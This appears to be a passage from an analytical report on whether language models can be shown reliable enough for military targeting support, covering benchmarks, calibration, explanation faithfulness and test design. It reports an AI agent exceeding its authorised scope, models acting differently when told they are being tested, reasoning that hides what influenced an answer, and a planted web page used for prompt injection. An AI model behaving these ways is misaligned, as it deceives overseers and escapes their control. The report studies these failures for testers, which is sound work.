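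Abort trials should begin when someone notices the problem, because an analyst may need to reach a commander, who may need to reach a ship, before an operator can press the button. Testers should jam the link in some trials, at the ranges and strengths they expect from the enemy, and record whether the weapon stopped before impact. Fifty-nine independent successes in a row would support a success rate above 95% with 95% confidence, but successes without jamming provide little evidence about the rate with jamming.

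Recall exercises would test whether staff can find an error after it has spread. Testers could insert a false entry in a training copy of the databases, let staff work with it for a week and then order its withdrawal. If staff removed 97 of 100 copies in an hour, the commander would know that the entry could still reach a strike planner through the other three. The exercise should also count summaries and briefings that repeat the entry as copies, because a planner might rely on them.

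### Matching autonomy to reversibility

Researchers outside the military have argued for decades that the degree of automation should depend on the consequences of error. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They wrote that designers can automate each stage to a different degree, and should consider both the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

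Paul Scharre applied a similar idea to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for CNAS. He argued that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends partly on how much damage it could do before a person can intervene. A weapon with one missile and a working radio link is less dangerous in this respect than a swarm that operators can't contact, even if both misidentify targets equally often.

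The Department of Defense's directive partly follows this reasoning. It requires tests of autonomous weapons to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". Its exemption for supervised defensive weapons also fits, because an operator can intervene and the targets are objects. The department could apply the same reasoning to decision support by requiring the most evidence at steps where errors are hardest to undo.

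Under such a rule, an army might let the screening system choose what to photograph next without a human check. It might also let software suspend a target automatically when a new image shows a playground, because an officer can look at the image and restore the target. Adding a target automatically is riskier, even though an officer can delete it just as easily, because staff later in the process may assume that someone has already checked everything on the list.

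AI agents complicate this, because one agent can pass work to another before anyone has looked at it. Richard and colleagues warn that such delegation leaves less time between a failure and its consequences, and less time for an operator to intervene. If one agent adds a truck to a target list, a second assigns a missile and a third drafts the order, an error that people would have had all morning to correct could reach a commander's screen in under a minute. A mandatory stop between the agents would restore some of that time.

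### When waiting costs lives

A missed or delayed attack can also do permanent harm, for example if a launcher fires at a city while an analyst is checking a photograph. The planners of the Iran campaign were under this kind of pressure. The Los Angeles Times reports that their task was to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond.

The uncorrected-error model leaves out launches that happen while a target is being checked. Suppose 2% of the 90 correctly flagged launchers fire during a 15-minute check, which is 1.8 launches a day. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong flags, skipping the check would prevent those launches but cause about 446 more wrong attacks a day. It would save lives on balance only if the average launch killed more than about 250 times as many people as the average wrong attack.

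If much better software raised five wrong flags a day instead of 495, the same reviewers would prevent only 4.5 wrong attacks. Skipping the check would then save lives overall if a launch killed more than two and a half times as many people as a wrong attack, which a missile aimed at an apartment block easily could. Attackers may not legally decide by this calculation alone, since they may not knowingly attack civilians to save others. But they must verify targets only as far as is feasible, and less is feasible when a launcher is about to fire.

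The argument for speed is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where waiting a few seconds can be fatal and a wrong interception often wastes only an interceptor. But the object hit by mistake may be a crewed aircraft, as in the Patriot shootdowns. The argument is much weaker for fixed sites like the one in Minab. Delay might still let officers leave a headquarters once the first bombs fell elsewhere, but planners who expect a war can recheck such sites beforehand.

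## Can a general-purpose model be shown reliable enough for targeting?

An image classifier does one job and gives one of a few answers, so testers can estimate its error rate from a few thousand labelled pictures. An analyst can ask a general-purpose model such as Claude, GPT or Grok almost anything, and the answer may be a single word or a ten-page plan. A good score on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that the model will be reliable on another.

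Testers could probably show that a general-purpose model is reliable at a narrow task with answers they can check, such as matching a target record to a list of schools. Public experiments fall far short of showing that one is reliable at proposing targets. For proportionality judgments, testers have no agreed right answers to score the model against.

### Language models in simulated command

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put language models in command of simulated countries and counted how often they attacked civilians. Each simulation had six countries, all run by the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 or LLaMA-3.1). In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets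 such as ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Each model played 30 simulations, spread over three regions.

LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, respectively. A simulation could contain 252 actions, and picking at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, so even LLaMA-3.1 made far fewer than chance would predict. But the list labelled the hospital as a hospital, so the models didn't have to identify it from a blurry image. They still attacked civilian targets too often to say that they reliably complied with the principle of distinction.

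Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed casualty value based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average value of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Since the values were fixed, the models must have moved towards deadlier kinds of target as the war went on. Testers who ask each question only once, with no prior history, would miss such a change.

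These results are better evidence of how the models differ from one another than of what they would do at a headquarters. Drinkall acknowledges that making half of the listed options strikes may have encouraged the models to attack. No human officers played the same game, he didn't try other wordings of the instructions, and all three models are now old. The estimates are also rough, with 30 simulations per model, and the only clear difference in the average number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

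*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. It asked each model for a course of action and counted how often the model respected the legal constraints that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop did so between 31% and 38.5% of the time. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%.

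The best of these scores is much better than chance but far too low for unsupervised use. If 2,000 strikes each involved one legal constraint, an 8% failure rate would mean 160 unlawful strikes.

The scores may also be too generous. Three military lawyers wrote checklists for marking the answers, but three of the tested models did the marking, by majority vote. These included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came first and second, so both helped to mark their own answers. The scores also seem to leave out scenarios that a model refused to answer, and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about 25 of the 136. The commercial models refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union. An army fighting in the Middle East could find that its assistant stops answering and that nobody has a score for that region.

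Neither study included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any version of Grok. The models inside Maven may also behave differently from those tested, because they run with different instructions and documents.

### The same question, different answers

An image classifier that is no longer being trained normally gives the same picture the same label. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two analysts who ask it the same question may get different answers.

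*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured differences in how AI models answer questions about nuclear policy. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country concerned and adding sentences. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

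In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts. Gemini was the most consistent, at 72%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least, at 25%. On 24% of prompts a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A commander who asked once would not know that asking again a minute later could produce the opposite advice.

The test concerned nuclear policy, which differs greatly from deciding whether a truck is a launcher, and it used a setting that allows plenty of randomness. An army could reduce the randomness, which would help, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which repeated runs varied substantially even at settings that users expect to give identical answers. They also describe two staffs who give the same problem to the same planning agent and receive different plans, although neither staff has made a mistake. Each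 plan might be acceptable, but a tester would still have to run the agent many times to learn how much its plans can differ and how bad the worst one is.

A model can also be consistent but have poor judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, while Claude never did. Jensen and colleagues also summarise Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which models led opposing states through simulated nuclear crises. Under pressure, the models sometimes scaled back their violence, but they never made a concession or withdrew. This behaviour was consistent, but a government probably would not want it in an adviser.

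### Wording, place and the presence of a test

Testers can't assume that a model will look at the same evidence however a question is worded. An analyst might ask it to confirm that a building is a barracks, or ask whether there is any reason to doubt it. A careful colleague would look at the same evidence in both cases.

The evidence on wording is mixed. Jensen and colleagues added sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. DeepSeek then chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, and two other models about 4 points more often, but the remaining five didn't change significantly. Changing which country was deciding had a larger effect. In otherwise identical scenarios, the eight models chose nuclear options an average of 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference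 may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

Drinkall found a difference that is harder to defend. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.8 times as many strikes on dual-use targets, such as power stations and ports, when the same invented crisis was set in the Middle East rather than the South China Sea. Civilian strikes did not differ significantly by region for any model, so the effect may be limited. But a tester who ran only the South China Sea version would have underestimated how often Gemini-2.5 attacks dual-use targets.

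A common measure of sensitivity to wording can miss answers that change when questions are reworded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides a model's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. Suppose that rewording 1,000 questions turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. The ratio is still 1, even though rewording changed whether the model was right in 100 cases. For targeting, testers should count the answers that changed.

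Richard and colleagues point out that a language model may treat text it retrieves as an instruction, not just as information. Classifiers don't have this weakness, though an enemy can fool a truck detector with paint. To exploit it, an enemy might publish a web page that tells any AI reading it to describe a certain warehouse as an arms depot. Testers can try such attacks, but they can't list in advance everything that an agent with internet access might read.

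Some models also behave differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The scenarios varied in their chance of success, public support, economic cost, and civilian and military casualties. In half the trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the start. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so this evidence is newer than the simulations of command.

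The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties were the most important for 12 models with it, mainly because the chance of success and public support counted for less. An examiner who used the sentence would have wrongly concluded that most models put civilians first in ordinary use.

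The sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so it may have worked as an ordinary instruction to be more humane. Chupilkin can't separate the two effects, so the result is not evidence that the models were hiding anything. The sentence is also unusually blunt. Still, the result gives testers a good reason to make test files look like real ones, mix them into normal work, and compare the answers with those from an announced test.

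### Secret training data and frequent updates

Testers also need cases that the developer has never used, and these are hard to identify for a language model. The developers of most commercial language models don't disclose their training data, which probably includes a large part of the public internet. If testers ask a model about the white Toyota that analysts followed through Kabul in August 2021, its answer may come from published accounts of the outcome rather than from the evidence in the test.

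Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing names and discarding scenarios that the models seemed to recognise. Their more rigorous check for memorised text needs technical details that only open models provide, so they couldn't apply it to Claude, GPT or Gemini. Armed forces can avoid this problem more easily than universities because they have classified files that no developer has seen.

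Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a model's performance on old files may still be a poor predictor of its performance in a new war. A model that reads Arabic police reports well might do badly with Persian property records.

Model updates also complicate reliability evidence. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), researchers tested AI agents on 507 simulated business tasks, running each task 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 70 of the tasks every time, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, did so on 241. An army that had frozen the older version to keep its test results valid would have missed this improvement. An army using a commercial service may not be able to freeze a version at all, because such services can change without notice, as Chupilkin mentions among the limits of his study.

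Even the same version can perform differently after engineers compress it to fit on a smaller computer. When Li and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits to 4, its legal compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. The model was already weak, and a large one might lose less. Still, a force that tests a model in a data centre and then compresses it to run in a vehicle has to test it again.

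### Capability and dependability

A model that succeeds every time on half its tasks is far more useful than one that succeeds half the time on all of them, because testers can find out which tasks it does well and use it only for those. An average score doesn't distinguish the two. Rabanser and colleagues therefore calculate a consistency score for each task, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

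They applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models on two sets of tasks, and concluded in February 2026 that two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The newer business-task results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on some runs and failed on others in 215 of the 507 tasks, compared with 160 for Claude Opus 5. The two studies used different tasks, so the newer results don't refute the earlier conclusion, but it may be out of date for the newest models.

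Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs, and it completed 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 runs. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would probably not have completed any of them 20 times in a row. Its failures were instead concentrated in particular tasks, which helps anyone who wants to approve it for some uses and not others. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once on 87% of tasks but on all 20 runs for only an estimated 22%, so a vendor who could choose which run to show a general could make it look more reliable than it is.

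The ranking can also depend on whether someone will check the result. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks completely at least once in five attempts, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five attempts, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer who can try several answers and keep one that works might prefer Claude. For unsupervised use, solving a task every time matters more, and even GPT-6 Astra did that on only 15 tasks.

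None of this evidence comes close to showing the reliability required for a strike. Even if the runs are independent, twenty successes in a row only rule out an error rate above about 14%.

The best-known measure of AI progress sets an even lower bar for reliability. METR, an American research organisation, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time and fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 report, put this 50% time horizon at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, before a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest horizon METR's tasks can measure.

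METR also calculates an 80% horizon, the shorter task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that this horizon was doubling roughly every four months, so reliability is improving too. But a system that is wrong 20% of the time would be useless for approving strikes. To support a claim that a model succeeds 99% of the time at a given task length, testers would need about 300 different tasks of that length and no failures.

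More importantly, METR's time horizons don't measure performance on targeting at any success rate. They come mostly from software tasks, where a computer can often check whether the answer works and a program that fails its tests can be fixed. An analyst trying to determine whether a building is still a barracks may have only a few old photographs and a rumour, and may never learn the answer.

A capable model can also be undependable because it exceeds its permissions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Astra was presumably one of the most capable models in the world. An agent that exceeds its permissions could be a serious danger at a headquarters, for example if it edited a target list it was only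 supposed to read. But the tests did not concern targeting, and OpenAI published no error rate that an army could use. An agent that stays within its permissions could also still mistake a school for a barracks.

### The case for a narrow, frozen model

A careful army would use a model differently from most of these experiments. It could narrow the task, freeze the model version, limit the possible answers, require sources and test the whole procedure on thousands of cases. This is the best objection to the evidence so far, and it is probably right for some tasks.

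Suppose a model is used only to find outdated target records. It receives a database entry that lists a building as military, along with every newer document about the site. It must give one of three answers: a newer document contradicts the entry, none does, or the evidence is unclear. If it reports a contradiction, it must name the document and quote the passage. Ordinary software then checks that the passage appears in that document and rejects the answer if it doesn't.

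This design deals with several of the difficulties. The army writes the instructions once, so an analyst's choice of words no longer matters. The model reads only the documents in the file, which makes planted web pages less of a threat, though an enemy could still get a false report into the file. Testers can score the three possible answers much as they would score a classifier's labels. The army can also run the model five times on each file and send the file to an analyst whenever the answers differ. That catches unstable answers, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

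Ordinary software can also prevent the model from changing the target list. Human Rights Watch notes that formal methods, which engineers use to prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended, are difficult to apply to AI. They are much easier to apply to the simple program that controls what the AI may do. An army could therefore have very strong evidence that the model can't add a target, but only statistical evidence that it reads documents correctly.

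The quotation check catches passages the model invented but not passages it misunderstood. For example, a report might describe a new playground at the school next door, and the model could quote the report accurately but apply it to the wrong building.

Freezing has to cover everything that affects the answers: the model, its instructions, its numerical precision and the program that gathers the documents. If that program starts leaving out handwritten notes, the model will miss contradictions in them, even though the model hasn't changed.

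The test could then resemble one for a classifier. Testers would assemble files about many different sites, by different authors, in the languages the analysts work with. If they decided in advance to use 628 files with a real contradiction and the model missed no more than two, they could conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. They would also need a few thousand files without a contradiction to measure the model's false alarm rate.

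How low the miss rate must be depends on what the model replaces. If 50 of 1,000 target files contain a newer document that contradicts the database, a model that misses 4% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others would send 67 files to an analyst and overlook two outdated records. This result would justify adding the model if nobody had time to read the files before, because it would catch 48 outdated records that would otherwise go unnoticed. It might not justify dismissing analysts who used to read all 1,000 files, because they might have caught the two records the model missed, each of which could lead to a wrong strike.

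Richard and colleagues offer a useful way to check such reasoning, which is to divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence and an argument that connects them. Here the claim might be that the model misses fewer than 1% of contradictions in wartime files, and the evidence would be the 628 test files. The argument, that files in the next war will look like the ones in the test, is the weakest part because no number of test files can prove it. The army would therefore have to keep sampling the model's answers once the war began.

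Narrowing a general-purpose model also removes much of its appeal, which is that officers can ask it questions nobody planned for. Batir, the former Maven official, valued language models' ability to find patterns across thousands of detections, and a model with three permitted answers can't do that. Officers may also find ways around the limits. Maven's operators turned a video-analysis tool into a targeting tool, and an analyst with a chatbot on another screen will be tempted to ask it what the narrow model can't answer.

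### Which tasks have a right answer?

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one military AI system often doesn't apply to another, and that people should discuss particular systems and uses. It treats processing intelligence separately from nominating targets. This distinction is especially important for a language model, because it can do both in the same conversation.

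Matching records is the most promising task because someone can usually check whether two entries describe the same building. Language models could be good at it because names vary in ways that a simple search could miss. For example, officials might spell the name of the Minab school, Shajarah Tayyebeh, in several ways in Latin letters. Testers can collect hundreds of pairs of entries from towns with good ground surveys, and should concentrate on missed matches, which are the dangerous errors.

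Summaries of reports are harder to score. Testers can check each statement in a summary against the original and count those with no basis in it, but omissions are harder to count. A summary of the Minab file that was accurate in every sentence but left out the analyst's 2019 note would have been worse than no summary. To count omissions, somebody has to decide beforehand which facts a summary must contain, and experts won't always agree. If two experienced analysts agree on the essential facts in only 90% of reports, testers can't show that a model gets them right in 99%.

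The army could solve part of this problem by specifying facts that every summary must include, such as the date of the newest image, any mention of civilians and any doubt about the target's identity. Testers could then score those items separately, and the claim of reliability would cover only those items.

Proposing targets involves different kinds of questions. There is a right answer to whether an object is a missile launcher, although the army may have few confirmed examples. In many cases there is also a right answer to whether a man is a fighter, but testers often can't find it out. They might use data from earlier strikes, but forces rarely learn anything about the people they decided not to attack.

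Testers can't look up which target should be attacked first, because that depends on what the commander wants to achieve. Human Rights Watch cites reports that Maven, working with Claude, identified priority targets in Iran and helped select the munitions for them. Testers could check whether a recommended bomb would destroy a certain type of bunker, but to evaluate the priorities, they could at most ask experienced planners whether the ranking was sensible.

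A language model could therefore meet a statistical standard for some parts of proposing targets, such as recognising a few types of vehicle from several kinds of report. No public experiment has tested even this with a current model. Drinkall gave the models correctly labelled targets, and Li and colleagues gave them written scenarios, whereas an officer at a real headquarters first has to find out whether a target's label is correct.

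Proportionality is the hardest rule on which to show reliability, because the law has no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Li and colleagues turned the rule into a checklist based on earlier legal cases to mark answers, so they measured agreement with that checklist. Other lawyers could have written a different one, and the same answers might then have received different marks.

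A panel of judges can't settle the correct answer when its members disagree. If six of ten officers find a proposed strike proportionate, a model that sides with them is right by majority vote, even though four qualified people think it approved an unlawful attack. Jensen and colleagues faced the same difficulty with nuclear policy, and they measured how the answers were distributed and what changed them instead of grading them.

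Testers can run similar checks for proportionality. They can see whether a model found every clinic near the target and whether its casualty estimates match what investigators later counted. They can also change a detail that should make no difference, such as the civilians' nationality, and see whether the verdict changes. A model that fails these checks is unfit to advise on proportionality, but a model could still pass them while consistently giving civilian lives far too little weight.

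## Can AI models supply evidence about their own reliability?

Testing a general-purpose model properly takes thousands of cases with known answers and a lot of experts' time. A model could produce some of the material needed with much less work from experts. It can give a confidence level for an answer, explain the answer, write and mark test cases, and help draft the legal review.

A model's output doesn't prove much about its reliability by itself, because that reliability is still in doubt. The output can become evidence if somebody compares a large enough sample of it with answers that people established without the model. Confidence figures, test files and automated marks can all be checked this way. Explanations and draft legal opinions mostly can't, but they can help a human examiner decide where to look.

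### Stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a language model gives a confidence figure for each of the screening system's 199 daily flags, of which 100 are right. It gives 90% to 100 flags, 90 of which are right, and 10% to the other 99, ten of which are right. These figures are well calibrated, and analysts could use them to decide what to check first. A model that gave 50% to every flag would be about as well calibrated but useless, because the analysts would know no more than before. Good calibration also doesn't make an answer safe to act on. If the army attacked all 100 objects flagged at 90%, ten of the attacks would be wrong.

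*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right only 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. In one test, the models were given only a person's sex and minimum age, and had to guess the age at which the person would die and estimate the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. With a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. They were too cautious when the margin was 20 years, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true chance of 92.0%. If targeting is similar, an analyst would get the most exaggerated confidence figures in the hardest cases, such as a building with few records.

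These averages combine models that differed widely in confidence. Five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, had an average confidence of 53.5% on the life-expectancy questions and an average score of 54.2%. The other six had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

Some newer models are good at estimating how likely their answers are to be right, but not all. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and calculated each model's Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's stated probability that its answer is right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6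 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the single human volunteer (0.105). Five models scored worse than the guesser, including one of Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came last with 0.367.

A model can get a good Brier score partly by being accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and a confidence of 82.7% on every answer would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence figures helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

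An army would most need good calibration in a new war, when the inputs differ from those in the test. The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is mixed:

- *Training the model.* *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method that improved calibration on general-knowledge questions after training on mathematics, but concludes that calibration on unfamiliar tasks "remains challenging".
- *Adding a second program to estimate confidence.* According to *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), such programs can improve calibration on familiar tasks, but the gains don't reliably carry over to new ones.
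- *Using a method with a statistical guarantee.* *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method whose guarantee lapses when the new questions differ from those used to calibrate it. In practice it still held up fairly well when the language changed, with an average calibration error of 8 percentage points, compared with 14 for the probabilities the models assigned to their own words.

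A model's internals may contain better evidence of its reliability than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well, but that their stated confidence hardly follows it. Adjusting the output to match the signal reduced the calibration error. Using the signal requires access to the model's internals, which the buyer of a commercial model usually doesn't have.

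Without that access, testers can still check a model's confidence against cases with known answers. They need many cases at each level of confidence. If 90 of 100 answers given at 90% confidence are correct, the true accuracy at that level could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. With 900 answers and the same share correct, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

A model that is well calibrated on average can still be poorly calibrated for a particular kind of file. A model that saw only the old database entry for the Minab school might reasonably have been 95% confident that the site was military, because most such entries are correct. That confidence would not have helped the officer find out that this entry was out of date.

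### Explanations

An analyst who asks why the model labelled a truck a launcher will get a fluent answer, perhaps citing the shape of the cab and the netting. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually drove the model's answer. Testers can't simply look inside the model to check whether an explanation is faithful. Richard and colleagues point out that they mostly have to observe how the model behaves instead.

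A common way to test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer is to add a hint to the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the answer in a text hint, and Young checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

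The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was a statement that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This is worrying because targeting files often contain earlier judgements. A model might classify a building as a barracks because a previous report did, and then cite only the satellite image as its reason. The analyst would then treat the report and the model's classification as independent sources, although the model had relied on the report.

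The explanation in a model's final answer can be even less informative than the reasoning before it. Young used a rough keyword count and found that the models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its final answers. An army that buys a model should therefore ask whether its analysts will see the reasoning or only the answer.

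These percentages depend heavily on the experiment. An earlier study found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young found 74.8% for the same model. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a different marking standard or an updated model could explain the gap. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no influence. The experiments are therefore better evidence that explanations can leave out something important than of how often this happens.

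Written reasoning is more trustworthy for some tasks than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation, and a finding that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model probably needs less written reasoning to identify a truck in a photograph than to work out whether six documents contradict one another, so its explanation of the truck identification may be less trustworthy.

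OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that that model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An army can't assume that a more capable model will give a more dependable account of its answers.

A model's explanation is useful when it contains facts that somebody can check. If the model labels a site military and cites guard towers in the image, an analyst can look for the towers. Finding them would support the label, but it wouldn't show that the model relied on them. Engineers could test that by removing the towers from the image and seeing whether the label changes. They could also add a sentence to half of the test files stating that the brigade commander believes the site is military. If the model then labels many more sites military in that half than in the other, testers have good evidence that a commander's opinion affects its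 labels, whatever reasons it gives.

### Generated test files

Writing realistic test cases by hand is slow. Matthew ffrench-Constant wrote all 200 questions for ConfidenceBench without AI help, to keep them out of models' training data. A language model could write 1,000 target files overnight, varying the type of building, the language and the age of the records.

The simplest way to make such a test trustworthy is to set the right answers before the model writes anything. For the narrow task of finding outdated records, a tester's program could pick 500 of the 1,000 files to contain a contradiction, then instruct the model to include one in each, such as a newspaper report that a certain barracks became a clinic in 2021. Because the program has a record of which files contain a contradiction, it can score the results without another model's opinion.

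Somebody still has to check that the writer followed the instructions. If the writer left out the contradiction in 3% of those 500 files, a perfect system would appear to miss 15 contradictions, and the test could not show that any system's miss rate was below 1%.

When a model writes a test, the cases it leaves out are hard to notice. Suppose the model being tested often misreads handwritten notes, and 10% of real contradictions appear only in such notes. If the model writing the test always puts contradictions in typed reports, the test will contain none of these cases, and generating 100,000 files instead of 1,000 won't help. Using another company's model to write the test might help, but commercial models learn from much of the same public text and may have similar gaps.

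Test files generated by AI models are better for finding failures than for proving reliability. If a system mistakes a clinic for a barracks in a generated file, and an expert agrees that the file is realistic and the answer is wrong, the failure is real even though a model wrote the file. But if the system makes no mistakes on generated files, that is evidence of its reliability only on similar files, and a war will produce other kinds.

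### Automated marking

A program can't grade a system's summary or plan just by comparing it with an answer key. Testers can instead give a second model a marking guide and have it score thousands of answers. How much testers can trust those scores depends on how closely they match human experts' scores.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, roughly as often as people agreed with one another. It also found that models tend to favour longer answers and can be swayed by the order of the answers. These results are old and concern everyday questions, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would agree with military lawyers about a strike.

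A high rate of agreement can also mean very little when most answers get the same mark. Suppose a lawyer and a model each mark 95% of answers as lawful. They would agree 90.5% of the time even if their marks were unrelated. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the lawyer and the model agreed on 92% of answers, kappa would be only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

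Young's results show that automated marks can depend heavily on the marking procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 marked 10,276 cases and found that the hint was acknowledged in 69.7% of them. A keyword search combined with a panel of three other models put the figure at 82.6% for the same cases. For the hint about the Stanford professor, the two results were 53.9% and 97.3%. Part of the difference probably comes from how acknowledgement was defined, because the keyword search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. No human marked a sample, so we cannot tell which procedure was more accurate.

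The marking model can also make the same errors as the system under test. Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers. The marking model misreads one kind of document in the same way as the system, so it overlooks 40 of the mistakes, and it catches nine of the other ten. The test would then show an error rate of 0.9% instead of 5%. In WARBENCH, the combat benchmark by Li and colleagues, models that took the test also marked it, which makes this kind of undercount more likely.

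Human experts can detect the problem without marking every answer. In this example, the marker passed 991 answers, of which 41 were wrong. If experts marked 300 of those 991 at random, without seeing the model's marks, they would find about 12 of the wrong answers. Testers could use that result to correct the overall error rate. The experts should also mark some of the answers the marker failed, in case it is rejecting good ones.

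### Help with the legal review

Research on language models and the law of war has mostly tested whether models answer questions about the rules correctly or refuse to help break them. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions based on the American military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. The models differed substantially in how well they followed these rules, and the paper reports "systematic failures". Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models requests that openly violated humanitarian law. Most of the models refused, though some refusals were clearer than others.

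A legal reviewer's job is harder than knowing a rule or refusing an openly unlawful request. A model that refuses to help bomb a hospital may still help plan the strike if the file lists the hospital as a barracks. In Drinkall's simulations, models attacked targets that were plainly labelled as civilian, which also suggests that a model's answers to legal questions may be a poor guide to the actions it chooses.

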